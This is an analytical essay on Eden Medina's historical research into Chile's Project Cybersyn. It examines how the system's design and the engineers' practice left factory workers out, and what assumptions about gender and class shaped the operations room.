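# Eden Medina on worker participation and the limits of Project Cybersyn's political design

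## What Project Cybersyn was and how workers were meant to take part

Project Cybersyn was a computer and telex system that Chile's socialist government developed between 1971 and 1973 to help it manage nationalised industry. Its designers also promised that it would give workers a part in running the economy. Eden Medina, a historian of technology, studied the project in her MIT dissertation, *The State Machine* (2005), and in a book, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). Her research draws on archives and interviews with people who built the system, and part of it examines how events in the factories differed from what the designers had promised.

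### The state sector and its managers

Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970 at the head of Popular Unity, a coalition of left-wing parties, and set out to make Chile socialist within its existing constitution. He wanted to transfer major industries from foreign companies and a few rich Chilean families to the state, redistribute income, and give workers a part in management. In the first year, GDP grew by 7.7 per cent and factory workers' real wages rose by an average of 30 per cent, according to Medina's 2006 article, *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*.

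The state sector grew faster than the government could staff it. By the end of 1971, according to the same article, the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other private companies. Medina (2015), in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, counts more than 150 enterprises under state control by then, including twelve of the twenty largest in Chile. The larger figure presumably includes plants the state ran but did not yet own. Much of the pressure came from workers, who sometimes seized their factories against Allende's wishes. Fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year had been on the government's list.

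The government appointed managers called interventors to run these plants, replacing the old managers under a 1932 decree. The coalition divided the posts equally among its parties, regardless of how much talent each had to offer. Many interventors were competent, but some were completely unqualified and others were corrupt. Communists complained that some interventors had the same kind of houses and cars as the previous managers. In some plants, workers would not listen to an interventor from another party.

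Workers had a formal role in management that did not involve computers. The government and the CUT, the national trade union federation, agreed on basic norms for participation in enterprises that the state owned wholly or in part. *Nueva Economía*, the journal of the state planning office ODEPLAN, published the norms in 1972 with an article by Guillermo Campero on how they were working in practice. The state and workers were to run each enterprise jointly through an administration council that included shop-floor workers and state representatives. The CUT insisted that unions stay separate from the councils so that they could keep pressing workers' claims and monitor the councils' work.

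Campero's article supports the government, which makes its account of the difficulties more useful. In the first six months, before the norms, arrangements ranged from small concessions to workers fully directing production. Even after the norms, the councils fitted badly with the sector committees, which set economic policy for each branch of industry. The committees had fixed their policies before the councils existed and tended to keep dealing directly with the factory's administrator, which caused friction with the workers on the councils. Cybersyn's alerts would follow the same route, from a plant's manager to its sector committee.

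### Flores, Beer and Allende's demand

CORFO, the state development corporation, was responsible for nationalising industry. Its third-ranking official was Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer. As a student, he had worked for the Chilean team of a consulting firm run by the British cybernetician Stafford Beer. Beer's field was management cybernetics, the study of how organisations regulate themselves through communication and feedback. In July 1971 Flores wrote to Beer to ask how to apply it to the nationalised sector. Beer offered to drop other contracts to work on the project, and he arrived in Santiago that November.

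Beer brought with him his "viable system model", a five-level scheme based on the human nervous system. In a Chilean enterprise, level one was the individual plants, which ran themselves within limits. Level two passed the plants' figures between them and up to level three, the director of operations. Level four planned ahead, and level five set the overall direction. The upper two levels were to intervene in production only when the lower three could not cope with a serious problem. Beer held that the same structure repeated at every scale, with plants inside enterprises, enterprises inside branches of industry, and so on up to the nation.

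On 12 November 1971 Beer explained all this to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. Allende asked for a system that would behave in a "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic manner". When Beer reached level five, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, the people." These words come from Beer, who published his account ten years later and repeated it to Medina in 2001. In an excerpt from the book that *Cabinet* printed in 2012, Medina notes that the interpreter, Roberto Cañete, confirmed the story in 2003. Cañete had also worked on the project, so both witnesses had a stake in it. But Allende also told the French writer Régis Debray, in conversations published in 1971, that he favoured a centralised economy and that companies would have to conform to the government's planning.

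### The four components

Beer and a small Chilean team settled on four components. One of these, Cybernet, was a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines or radio links. The state telecommunications company had 400 machines in storage that the previous government had bought but never installed, so the team did not have to import them when foreign currency was short. Beer described real-time control in his early reports, but each enterprise could send its figures only once a day.

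Cyberstride was the software that checked those figures, running on the only mainframe the project could get time on. *Project Cybersyn*, Medina's later adaptation from the book, describes its method as Bayesian forecasting. As each new figure arrived, the program compared several explanations for it: a steady trend, an accelerating one, a jump to a new level, or a one-day anomaly. It then revised its forecast. The third component, CHECO, was a simulator of the Chilean economy on which officials could try out policies. It never got past the experimental stage. The last component was the operations room, a prototype in Santiago with seven chairs and wall displays, where officials would meet to discuss the data and decide what to do.

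### One index, from the factory to CORFO

Cybersyn's basic unit of information was the production index, a single figure measuring something such as raw material used, energy consumed or absence from work. The steps below follow the design in Medina's 2006 article, but the mill and the numbers are invented.

Suppose a textile mill employs 400 people. Engineers have studied the plant and set the normal range for absence at 3 to 9 per cent and the recovery time at four days.

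1. On day one, 24 people are absent, which is 6 per cent. The mill sends the figure by telex, Cyberstride finds it within the range and discards it, and no one higher up has to look at it.

2. On day two, 52 people are absent, or 13 per cent. Cyberstride issues an algedonic signal, Beer's name for an alert that goes first to the factory. Only the interventor receives it, and he has four days to deal with the trouble as he sees fit.

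3. From day three to day six, absence stays between 12 and 13 per cent. A run like this looks like a jump to a new level, and the odds that it was one bad day shrink with each figure.

4. The recovery time runs out. The Cyberstride team alerts the textile committee, the sector committee at CORFO responsible for the mill.

5. If the committee cannot solve the problem either, the alert goes to CORFO's general management, which can take it to the operations room. CORFO's senior management has the last word on how to intervene.

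That was the design, but Isaquino Benadof, who headed the Chilean software team, recalled that his office sent results to CORFO without notifying the interventors.

Beer called the choice of recovery time "designing freedom" because it determined how much independence a factory had. With a recovery time of zero, the mill would have to answer to Santiago for even brief problems, while a very long one would leave it to handle problems alone. Engineers from CORFO and the State Technological Institute chose the recovery time, and the independence it allowed belonged to the interventor, since only he received the first alert.

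The system registered workers' discontent through the absence index, which the team labelled "social unease" and calculated as the number of employees absent divided by the number on the payroll. Medina's *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* describes the same measure as worker satisfaction, judged by the share of people present. The measure was crude, because it would count a flu outbreak or a bus strike as unrest and treat angry workers who turned up as content. It also didn't record why people were absent. If the interventor himself was the cause of the trouble, he was still the first to hear of it, and he had the whole recovery time before anyone above him did. The index counted workers but gave them no way to contribute knowledge or control anything.

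Medina's accounts differ on how many such figures each factory sent. Her 2006 article says that engineers picked about five critical variables per plant. Her 2015 essays, *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* and *The Cybersyn Revolution*, the latter written for general readers in *Jacobin*, both say ten to twelve. On either count, the government could not see most of what went on in a plant, and the 2015 essays treat this as a protection for the factory. It also made the choice of indices important, since anything left off the list would never set off an alert.

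### What workers were supposed to do

A factory model was a quantified flow chart of a plant's production. The people who built it used it to select the indices and work out what counted as normal. The first part of the plan for worker participation was therefore to bring workers into the modelling, and the engineers had explicit instructions to develop the models with workers' committees. Workers would participate by supplying their knowledge of how the plant ran, which engineers would turn into code.

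Workers were also meant to use the system. Each nationalised factory was to have a simplified operations room, with blackboards instead of projection screens, where workers would meet, follow the plant's figures and make decisions. The room would also connect them to the chain of command above the plant. Beer began developing training programmes to teach workers' committees about the system and how to use it. At his request, the folksinger Ángel Parra wrote a song about the project for factory workers.

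MADEMSA, a maker of electrical appliances, offers one example of how workers might have used Cybersyn. Its interventor told Medina that employees took an interest in the plant's indices, which served as a basis for bonuses and encouraged them to think of output as collective. He also directed the state computer company, so he had reason to think well of the system. But he also said, according to a note to the Spanish translation of the article (Medina 2014, in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*), that MADEMSA stopped all work on Cybersyn when he left, so what workers could do with the figures depended on who was managing the plant.

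The plan was vaguer about control. A 1973 CORFO diagram, adapted in the same translation, puts the administration council at level five of the enterprise, next to the general manager or interventor. On paper, this combines the agreement with the CUT and Beer's model. But Medina's description of level five mentions only the interventor, and the alert went to him, not the council. Herman Schwember, a member of the project team, later drew the model with one worker at level one, where production happens, and another at level five. He also wrote that workers should learn to accept expert advice, and even to demand it when necessary.

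The two kinds of participation might have come together at the Yarur textile mill. Its workers had pushed the government into nationalising it, and the Economic Ministry encouraged its managers to bring workers into management. The government also sent engineers to build production models, and Yarur became one of the first factories linked to Cybersyn. When Medina interviewed its former general manager, Vicente Poblete, in 2003, he recalled other episodes from his time there but not the computer system. By then thirty years had passed and he had been held in a prison camp, so his failure to recall it is weak evidence about the mill in 1972.

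### Beer's proposal of 1972

In a 1972 report to the Chilean government, Beer went beyond the original plan and proposed that workers should control Cybersyn, rather than managers or government technocrats. He also recommended that workers, rather than engineers, build the factory models. The best person to model a factory, he argued, was "the man whose life is spent working in it". He also drew on Marx's idea of alienated labour, which the team often discussed, to argue that people who used their heads as well as their hands would feel less estranged from their work. He wrote to Allende too, urging that workers learn to make models instead of turning to technocratic experts.

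Medina's writings do not give an exact date for the proposal for worker control. *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* dates it only to 1972, while the adaptation from Medina's book places Beer's insistence on it in the months after the truck owners' strike of October 1972. In a report he wrote that October, Beer said the target was "to transform the whole of industrial management" within a year.

Whichever date is right, the project was already well under way. The team had hoped to finish the whole system by October 1972. By then the telex network was working, and the government relied on it during the strike. A temporary version of Cyberstride had produced its first printout on 21 March, but the permanent version still needed a study of every nationalised enterprise. The operations room was not ready until late December. Engineers had spent months visiting plants, choosing indices and setting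 normal ranges, with a target of thirty enterprises on line by August 1972 and more than a hundred by May 1973. To adopt Beer's proposal, the government would have had to take the modelling away from the people already doing it, during an economic crisis and on a timetable the team was struggling to meet.

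## How engineers built the factory models and where workers were left out

Most of the people already doing the modelling were young engineers from CORFO and the State Technological Institute (INTEC). Tomás Kohn, who joined INTEC in March 1972 after finishing a master's degree in mechanical engineering at Louisiana State University, modelled textile plants, including the Yarur, Sumar and Bellavista mills. "For most of us it was probably our first job," he told Medina in 2003. His and his colleagues' recollections make it possible to follow a model from the factory visit to the computer, and to compare who was meant to make the decisions at each step with who made them.

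### From the factory visit to the punched card

Most plants probably had the workers' committees that the engineers were told to work with. The government and the CUT had agreed on norms that called for the workers in each section of a plant to elect production committees. According to Juan Espinosa and Andrew Zimbalist, 76 per cent of public enterprises had adopted the norms in full or modified form by June 1972.

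Kohn, however, began with the interventor and then went to "the engineering side of the company". He described the method as top-down and "a fairly technocratic approach", which did not involve "speaking to the guy who was actually working on the mill". When Medina asked about the participation Beer had described, he could not recall any. Eugenio Balmaceda, who modelled forestry and construction firms for INTEC, also worked only with their directors. He remembered describing the project in general terms to assembled workers, who he said were "totally in favor". He added that they could not have had many doubts, because the subject was so technical. Their response is some evidence of goodwill, but Balmaceda was not asking them how the plant ran.

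The engineers then chose the variables, although Beer had wanted workers to help pick the key indicators. Kohn's group concentrated on physical production and capacity, paid less attention to finance, and included some indices for hours worked and absence. Workers might have added accidents or the condition of the machines, but neither Kohn nor Balmaceda described asking them.

The engineer then drew the flow chart, which showed how the chosen quantities depended on one another. CORFO thought workers had most to offer at this stage, because they knew the bottlenecks and the limits of the equipment, and so how much the plant could produce. In its 1973 report on the project, CORFO also said that a worker who helped to quantify the plant would learn how his own job affected the rest of it, and could compare current output with what was possible.

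CORFO reported promising results at two firms, INSA and Muebles Easton, where defining the indices had started "a process of general participation of executives and workers". This is the best evidence from the time that workers took part in any modelling. But it comes from the agency that ran the project, and CORFO admitted there was much more to do.

The next step was to set the normal range for each index and the recovery time. Beer wanted workers to take an active part in setting the values that triggered an alert. In a note to *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, Medina writes that engineers and operations research scientists "almost exclusively set these values in practice". She does not say what the exceptions were. Although this step looked like one of the most technical in the procedure, it was probably the most political, because the values determined what the government would treat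 as an emergency.

Finally, the engineers turned the chart into computer code and put it on punched cards for the mainframe. Nobody had planned for factory workers to take part in this step. Programming was a job for white-collar staff, mainly at ECOM, the state computer company. Beer compared the finished tools to automated machinery, in that workers had to know how to use them and what they were good for, but not how they worked inside.

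This fits awkwardly with a claim in both of Medina's 2015 essays that building the models would, in theory, have let workers "open up the black box of the computer". A worker who had drawn the chart and set the ranges would have known which figures went in and what counted as normal, but not how Cyberstride decided whether a bad figure was a one-day anomaly or the start of a trend.

### What workers heard about the project

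Medina found that engineers often ignored workers and dealt directly with management, or condescended to the workers. They also tended to emphasise the project's technology over its politics, which helped them avoid labour conflicts. Balmaceda said that he and his colleagues tried to make their presentations "as technical as possible". Kohn remembered an engineer, he thought at Yarur, who disliked the changes taking place in the country and was difficult to deal with, but could work quite openly on technical matters. Leaving out the politics made it easier to work with people like him, but it also meant that workers did not hear that they were supposed to have a say.

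The team did make some plans to reach workers. Project notes suggested handing out empanadas, or a popular dessert called *huesillos con mote*, to get their attention at presentations. But the training programmes that Beer and his colleagues drew up never materialised, nor did the simplified operations rooms for factories. Beer had assumed that workers would demand the tools once they understood their value, but the workers did not know the tools existed.

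### Yarur and MADEMSA

Beer's plan should have had its best chance of working at the Yarur mill. It was the oldest and largest textile mill in Chile, with about 3,000 workers, and it already had its own computer and telex machines. Its technical staff had also protested before, in 1966, when five employees of the data-processing division set off a stoppage over their working conditions.

The workers were also used to asking for information. Peter Winn, a historian of the mill, describes a general assembly at which they rejected the annual financial report. They objected that parts were too technical, that other parts were inappropriately political, and that they had only heard it read out. They insisted on a version they could understand and use in later decisions.

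Yet Yarur's workers do not seem to have known about Cybersyn. Patricio Taulis, the interventor in charge of finance, told Medina and Winn in 2003 that it was "absolutely unknown" among them. He said he had sent the mill's indices to CORFO himself, perhaps with help from his assistant. "There was no democracy," he said, and "the data were the most important, period."

His predecessor, Juan Francisco Sánchez, never came across Cybersyn at the mill, though he had friends in Flores's party circle and knew Beer's ideas. He may have left before the modellers arrived. Taulis's account is better evidence than the former general manager's failure to recall the system, because Taulis could describe his own part in running it.

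Textile workers objected to the kind of management that Cybersyn served. In July 1972, delegates from the nationalised mills met the government for three days to assess the first year of state ownership. They asked for more representation in CORFO and, according to Winn, attacked its textile committee as bureaucratic and undemocratic. Their complaints were not about Cybersyn, which most of them did not know about. But the textile committee would receive unresolved alerts from the mills, so better data would have helped a committee that the workers already considered top-down.

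MADEMSA is the only case Medina found in which a manager described workers using the system. Raimundo Beca, the interventor who remembered the bonuses, could not say what the workers thought of it. He also headed ECOM, which may explain why Cybersyn was more visible at MADEMSA than elsewhere. He described workers using the figures the system produced, but not choosing the indices or setting the ranges, so they participated as users without controlling the system.

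To find workers who could give their own account, Medina went to meetings of the CUT, advertised in Chilean periodicals and contacted labour leaders from the Allende years. None of the workers she interviewed remembered the project by either of its names, and none had helped to build a factory model. The interviews cited in her 2006 article are with project members, officials and the biologist Humberto Maturana. Her account of how engineers treated workers therefore relies almost entirely on engineers and managers.

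This is less of a weakness on the main point than it seems, because Kohn and Taulis were describing their own failure to involve workers and had little to gain by inventing it. The workers' silence is harder to interpret, because thirty years and a dictatorship separated the events from the interviews, and Medina could reach only a small part of the workforce. A mechanic could also have answered an engineer's questions in 1972 without learning that the answers were for a national computer system. Medina cites no workers from MADEMSA, INSA or Muebles Easton, who would be the most useful witnesses.

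### The quarrel over technocracy

Some of the engineers saw the problem at the time. On 19 April 1973 Kohn wrote to Beer that managers did not accept or even understand the project's final objective, "the revolution in management". He had not met one who was really motivated by it, and only a few members of the team explained the ideas at all. Managers accepted the work as long as it gave them tools for "a more effective traditional management". He warned that without care the result might be more bureaucracy.

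When Medina showed Kohn the letter thirty years later, he was embarrassed by how arrogant he had been. The letter is still some of the strongest evidence available, because Kohn wrote it while the project was running and was criticising his own work. He was also one of the engineers who had gone to the managers instead of the workers.

Beer blamed part of the trouble on Raúl Espejo, the CORFO engineer who became overall head of the project after the October strike. The team had grown, Beer had no contact with most of its new members, and he considered resigning. In a paper of 27 April 1973, he warned that people who took the tools without the reorganisation would get "an old system of government with some new tools", and that the tools might even become "instruments of oppression".

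Espejo wrote to Beer on 22 May that, within the government, ideological problems came second in the short term. He argued that the team could build models for the economy's practical problems and that "through them we can dismantle the bureaucracy". Beer was not persuaded, and on 2 August he wrote to Allende to press for worker training programmes. He said that without answers on participation, all they had achieved "may well be wasted".

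Espejo had a reasonable case in May 1973. Prices had risen by 183 per cent in the year to March, and shortages were severe. Sánchez, by then at CORFO's textile committee, recalled that "our urgencies were brutal" and that he had little patience for the daily telexes the Cybersyn engineers wanted. But the crisis does not fully explain why workers were left out. Kohn started modelling textile plants in the spring of 1972, months before the strike, and he did not describe having consulted workers in that earlier period.

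Herman Schwember took a position between the two. He told workers to accept expert advice, which he thought would help them "avoid confusion of their role", but in the same paper he also wanted them to have effective channels to every level of the system. Yarur's workers had instead wanted the experts' information in a form that let them judge it for themselves.

### How far the system reached, and whether it protected factories

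By May 1973, Cybersyn had incorporated 26.7 per cent of the 420 enterprises under full or majority state ownership, or about 112 firms, which together brought in half of the sector's revenue. These are the government's own figures, from Allende's message to Congress that month, and they count firms connected "to some degree", which could mean anything from a telex line to a full set of working indices. Benadof, who ran the Chilean software team, remembered constantly having to remind managers to send their data as a great frustration. Still, the project reached a large share of Chilean industry, so its size does not explain why workers knew so little about it.

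Critics in the 1970s accused Cybersyn of centralising control, but Medina defends its design in essays from 2015. In Jacobin, Medina writes that the system "did not function as a form of abusive centralized control", because a factory had time to fix a problem before the government could step in. Medina makes the same argument more cautiously in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, adding that Beer overstated how far the system could promote freedom.

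The note about who set the values is attached to this argument. In it, Medina also concedes the critic Werner Ulrich's point that the system, not the factory, determined what counted as an emergency and when the government should step in. The *Jacobin* essay lacks this caveat, so its readers get the stronger claim without the evidence against it.

Benadof's recollection that his office did not notify the interventors weakens the claim further. If he was right, factories never got the head start they were meant to have. Medina suggests that practice may have differed from the plan because the system was unfinished, and this is one man's memory. But after the October strike CORFO also compiled a daily report on production, transport and points of crisis, which was delivered by hand to the presidential palace. Officials could therefore learn of a problem within days, whatever recovery time the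 engineers had set. The software could not stop them from acting on it early, since the government had appointed the interventor and could phone him.

The small number of indices is a better argument for the design because it protected workers from close surveillance, although it protected the interventor just as much.

### Could coded knowledge have weakened workers?

Medina also sees a danger in Beer's proposal that workers build the models themselves. She argues that Beer did not consider that coding workers' knowledge into software might eventually disempower them, especially if the political context changed. She does not explain how this would happen, but presumably workers have some power over managers because they know things about the plant that managers do not, and a model lets others use part of that knowledge without them. A government hostile to workers could then inherit the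 model and use it to set targets or replace experienced staff.

Harry Braverman described something similar in the United States in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He observed that computer-controlled machinery deskilled workers, even in specialised fields such as engineering, and that office computers made work more routine and let managers monitor each operator's output. Medina cites him mainly as a contrast to Chile, where the government's commitment to employment and worker participation allowed Beer to imagine computers that would give workers more power. But the contrast holds only while such a government is in office. The models would have stayed on the punched cards after an election or a coup, and Chilean workers might then have faced the conditions Braverman described.

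The argument applies better to Beer's proposal than to the system the engineers built. If the engineers took their information from managers and plant engineers, they coded little that only workers knew. Medina's two criticisms, that engineers ignored workers and that the software captured workers' knowledge, are therefore in tension. Medina nevertheless writes in the conclusion to *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* that her research has shown that the system itself "may have disempowered workers in the long term". The evidence about the modelling does not support this claim for most plants.

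Tighter targets and monitoring were a more plausible danger to workers than the loss of skill. A few indices would hold very little of what a worker knows. Nobody could learn from a daily figure for cotton used how to keep a worn spinning machine running, and nobody could have run Yarur from its model. But CORFO wanted workers to reveal bottlenecks and the output a plant could really achieve. Workers who keep such things to themselves have some control over the pace of work, and once the true capacity is in the model, a manager can hold them to it.

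The political context changed on 11 September 1973, but this did not test Medina's argument. The military tried several times to understand Cybersyn, failed, and dismantled the operations room. The new regime had little use for the models because its economic policies left no place for state control of industry. Medina acknowledges that parts of the 2015 argument are "necessarily speculative", since nobody knows how the system would have worked in the long term. Beer had also worried about oppression, but he expected it to come from officials who took the tools and dropped the participation. Medina argues that participation itself could have supplied what a later government needed.

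## The operations room and its assumptions about gender and class

Beer wanted workers at the top of the system as well as in the factories. In a December 1972 report quoted in Medina's dissertation, he called the operations room "the shop floor of Total Industry" and "a place for the workers". The team never set up the blackboard rooms it planned for factories, so the Santiago prototype is the best evidence of whom the designers expected to use such a room.

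### How the room worked

Gui Bonsiepe, who had studied and taught at the Ulm School of Design in Germany, led the industrial design group at INTEC that built the room. The group had nothing to copy, and its early sketches included layouts with ten chairs sharing a control panel, five chairs in a round room, and three chairs facing a series of screens. Medina describes these sketches in a chapter of *How to Design a Revolution* (2024), which she edited with Hugo Palmarola and Pedro Ignacio Alonso. The designers wanted a circular room, but the building made this difficult, so they settled on a hexagon.

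The designers put seven fibreglass chairs in a circle, facing inwards. An odd number prevented tied votes, and seven matched a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, who held that people cope best with between five and nine channels of information. The designers left out a table because they thought people would shuffle papers instead of talking. Beer believed that paper got in the way of communication, and the team banned writing in the room.

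An official looking up a textile mill, for example, would press one of three square buttons on the right armrest to bring up a menu on a large screen. The menu showed him which combination of buttons to press in the next row, and the mill's flow diagram, figures or photographs then appeared on one of three smaller screens. A diamond-shaped button with a red light showed that someone was using the system and locked out the other chairs. The left armrest had an ashtray and a space for a drink.

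Slide projectors behind the wall, connected to the chairs by wires under the floor, threw images onto the backs of the screens. The screens looked like televisions or computer monitors, but no computer drove them. Someone behind the wall tended the projectors and talked to the occupants by intercom. When an alert reached the room, this person put up a strip of acrylic tape with the name of the enterprise, the index, and an arrow showing whether the index was rising or falling. The strip went on a green block if the alert had reached the level of the enterprise, a yellow block for the sector, and a red block for the branch of industry.

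### Why there was no keyboard

One of the team's two reasons for using buttons instead of a keyboard was that factory workers would have no experience of typing, so large geometric buttons would make it easier for them to take part. Beer claimed that the buttons made the room suitable for workers, rather than a "sanctum sanctorum for a government elite".

The other reason concerned senior officials, who could not type because female secretaries typed for them. In a remark the Jacobin essay quotes, Beer wrote that a keyboard would "insinuate a girl between themselves and the machinery". He thought it vital for the people in the chairs to deal directly with the machine and with one another. He also liked that an occupant could thump the buttons to make a point.

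It is unclear whether the team had workers in mind from the start, or chose the buttons for officials and then noticed that they would suit workers too. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer dates the specifications for the room to March 1972. Medina's adaptation from her book, however, describes his insistence on access for workers, and his help with an interface that needed no typing, as part of his thinking after the October strike.

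The equipment probably also influenced the design. A slide projector can only move to another slide, so there was little to type, and ten buttons were enough to choose from a menu. The prototype might have had buttons regardless of what the team believed about workers and secretaries. Beer's explanation is good evidence of whom he pictured in the chairs, but weaker evidence that these beliefs determined the design.

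### Whom the designers had in mind

The team chose buttons over a keyboard because it thought the room's users couldn't type. Medina argues that it had particular users in mind, factory workers and government officials, and assumed that both were men. The people who could type were mostly women, and the buttons made their skill unnecessary. She infers that the team did not expect women or clerical workers to make decisions in the new Chile. In the Jacobin essay, she writes that the design choices reflected whom the team believed would hold power "and enforced that vision".

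On this reading, "worker" meant a man in a factory. A secretary at CORFO also worked for a wage, but the designers treated her as an obstacle between an official and a machine. Yet office work had ties to the labour movement. At Yarur, staff from the data-processing division joined industrial engineers to form an employees' union in early 1971. The buttons made the room easier for factory workers to use but left out other workers, many of them women.

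The designers' picture of a male industrial workforce was fairly accurate. According to the 1970 census, cited in Medina's dissertation, only 20 per cent of Chilean women worked outside the home, and about a fifth of those worked in factories. But some women did work in the mills that Cybersyn reached first. At Yarur, they made up a tenth of the workforce in 1970, or roughly 300 people. They had been the majority of its machine operators until the mid-1950s, when laws to protect female workers made them more expensive to employ and the Yarur family stopped hiring them. Men's predominance in factory work was partly the result of recent policy, which a revolutionary government could have changed.

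When Medina interviewed him, Beer defended the decision as a reflection of the existing structure of power in the Chilean government and a realistic view of who would be in the room. She asks why the government felt no need to change that structure. The government had named 1972, the year the team built the room, the "Year of the Woman", and Allende had appointed a woman, Mireya Baltra, as minister of labour. But most senior women in the government worked on health or food. In his anniversary speech of November 1971, Allende looked forward to the day when the Chilean woman "joins the struggle of her man, her father, her son, and her brother".

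Medina's question is a fair criticism of the government, but less so of a small design group that had to build a room for the existing officials. Her stronger evidence against the designers is that they treated class differently from gender. They knew that most workers had little formal education, and they changed the interface so that this would not keep them out. Yet their response to knowing that women did the typing in government offices was to change the interface so that men would not need them. Beer had noticed this division of labour, as his remark shows, but he didn't see it as something the room should help to change.

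### Did the buttons keep women out?

The Jacobin essay calls the buttons "a way to eliminate women from this decision-making space". The buttons removed the need for a typist, a subordinate job that was probably women's most likely way into the room. But a typist would not have been making decisions. She would have entered what an official told her to. Hearing the discussion and seeing the figures might have given her some informal influence, but she would not have had one of the seven chairs or a vote.

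The choice of people to fill the chairs kept women out of the operations room, and that choice depended on who held senior posts in CORFO and the government. The buttons did not favour men, and a keyboard would not have changed who was chosen. A woman who ran a spinning machine at Yarur was no more likely to type than the man next to her, so the new interface would have helped her just as much. Baltra could have pressed the buttons as easily as any other minister. Designers who wanted women in the room could have reserved seats for them, or planned for secretaries to join the discussion instead of typing for someone else.

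Medina also argues that the room encouraged masculine behaviour. She points to the ashtray, the space for a drink and the banging on the armrest, which one participant compared to "an ejaculation". She also notes that project members named Winston Churchill's underground war room as an inspiration. Several other participants told her that they did not remember the room as a male space. She rightly answers that assumptions about gender can shape a design without the designers being aware of them, but this also means that their denials cannot count against her argument. The "girl" remark is stronger evidence than the furniture, because women also smoked, drank and lost their tempers.

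The finished buttons were less suited to thumping than the designers had planned. According to Medina's 2024 chapter, the designers had wanted buttons 32 millimetres high that would travel 20 millimetres when pressed, but the team had trouble getting the parts. The finished buttons lay almost flush with the armrest and moved only 3 millimetres. They were also hard to use. When Allende tried them at the end of December 1972, the summer heat had affected the electronics, and Walker recalled that "you would push for one thing and something else would appear". Roberto Cañete, the interpreter, told Beer by telex that the equipment had "behaved awfully".

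The prototype never came into regular use, so the *Jacobin* essay's verb, "enforce," is too strong. All the evidence concerns what the team intended, so nobody can say whether workers would have found the buttons easier than a keyboard, or whether officials would have kept bringing their secretaries.

The claim that the room was open to workers needs the same caution. The buttons on the armrests would have let a worker operate the displays, but the alerts that reached the room were for CORFO's management to deal with. Workers would not have controlled or even used the system at the national level.

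Allende's last order to the team, on 8 September 1973, was to move the operations room into La Moneda, the presidential palace. Beer recalled that the president set aside one of the palace's most traditional and important rooms, and that the drawings were finished within three days. A committee from a textile mill would presumably have found it harder to use a room there than one in a factory. Some labour leaders might have had a place, since Medina writes in the *Cabinet* excerpt that Flores had proposed a command centre in the palace during the October strike, with representatives of the CUT alongside ministers and party leaders. They would have spoken for workers as members of a national federation, which is different from workers using the room themselves.

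### Women who worked on the room

At least one woman, the graphic designer Pepa Foncea, helped design the displays for the four main screens, including the images used to explain the economy. Bonsiepe had brought in graphic designers from outside INTEC for this work. They drew the flow diagrams by hand and had to make them clear to people with little scientific training, so the plan to admit workers depended on their drawings as much as on the buttons.

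Medina interviewed Foncea in 2006. After the coup, Foncea had burned books and documents about information design because she feared they would endanger her or her teammates. "We burned it," she said, but "it's not that we forgot it". A soldier, meanwhile, stabbed the slides one by one with a knife. Foncea, Bonsiepe, Walker and Fernando Shultz later helped rebuild the room at full size for an exhibition in Santiago, and MIT's *Designing a revolution* lists all four among the room's original designers.

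Her part in the project complicates the argument about gender without refuting it, because a woman could shape the room's displays while the team still imagined men reading them. The room's operation involved a similar division. Its occupants dealt "directly" with the machine only because other people had drawn the slides, loaded the projectors and changed the tape. Beer had removed the typist who stood between the official and the machinery, but the system still needed a human assistant, who was now out of sight behind the wall.

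In the 2024 chapter, Medina keeps her earlier view that the design encouraged masculine expression and refers readers to her 2011 book for the details. Drawing on Rachel Plotnick's history of the push button, *Power Button* (2018), she also argues that the armrests repeated a Cold War wish to control the outside world with a small movement of the hand. This criticism has less to do with gender, because the room would still have offered women or mill workers the feeling that they could run an economy by pressing buttons.

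The chapter also notes that the surviving photographs of people in the room show women and children, including an unnamed woman sitting in one of the chairs in the early 1970s. Medina says that these pictures run counter to the design. They show that women were not barred from the room, but not that any woman used it to make a decision. The woman in the chair may have been a colleague, a visitor or someone's relative, and the photographer may only have wanted to show the size of the chairs.

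In *Jacobin*, Medina had treated women mainly as people whom the design left out. She put more emphasis on what women did when she spoke about the exhibition in the newspaper article *How to design a revolution* (2024). She said that women might appear less often in the photographs and posters of the Allende years, but that they were major actors who helped to create the government's programme. The operations room does not fit this pattern, since women appear in the photographs even though its designers assumed they would be absent. In *How to Design a (Cybernetic) Revolution*, Ragas (2024) studied how visitors to the exhibition interacted with the reconstruction of a room that Chile's factory workers, men or women, had never had the chance to use.

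## How politics enters a technical system through design and use

The buttons in the operations room illustrate Medina's wider argument. She holds that a government's politics affect which systems its engineers think of building, and that the engineers then build in values and unexamined assumptions. The system's effects then depend on the organisation that adopts it and on who governs.

### Designing the relationships around a machine

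In *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Medina uses the term "sociotechnical engineering" for the attempt to design a technology, together with the social and organisational relationships around it, so that it upholds a distribution of power that suits a political project. In Cybersyn, those relationships were set partly by a rule that staff notify a factory first about its own problems, and by an instruction that engineers work with workers' committees. Both depended on people following them, because no program could enforce them.

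Medina's main evidence that politics opened up new designs is Beer's proposal that workers build the models and control the system, which she credits to the government's commitment to employment and participation. She concludes that a state can make technologists consider the public's interests even when these do not match profit or efficiency. In the Jacobin essay, she adds that a state can also have the opposite effect.

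Beer had conceived much of Cybersyn before he worked in Chile. His 1971 essay "The Liberty Machine" already described operations rooms that received current information, so that officials could act on expert knowledge without waiting for the bureaucracy. In Chile he gained money, staff and a national economy to work on. He also got the idea of including workers in the system there, but the team did less to carry out that part than any other. Chile's politics therefore influenced Beer's proposals more than the system the engineers built.

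Shortages affected the design too. Chile had about fifty computers, most of them outdated. IBM had cut back its operations there because it feared nationalisation, and the United States was restricting credit. Soviet planners collected large amounts of factory data and passed it up a hierarchy of computer centres, while Cybersyn's team had one mainframe and took a handful of figures from each plant. Medina treats this restraint as a lesson for today but acknowledges that technical limits made it necessary. A richer socialist government with the same values might have built a more intrusive system.

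The designers also disagreed about which values to build in. According to *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, the coalition's parties and the technologists themselves had so many views of how to make Chile socialist that embodying a political ideal in a machine was difficult, if not impossible. The designers built in some assumptions without debate, as the keyboard decision showed.

Medina writes in the same book that Cybersyn could support participation or decentralised control only while people maintained the relationships its designers had specified, and that if those relationships changed, the same system could produce very different kinds of power, including totalitarianism.

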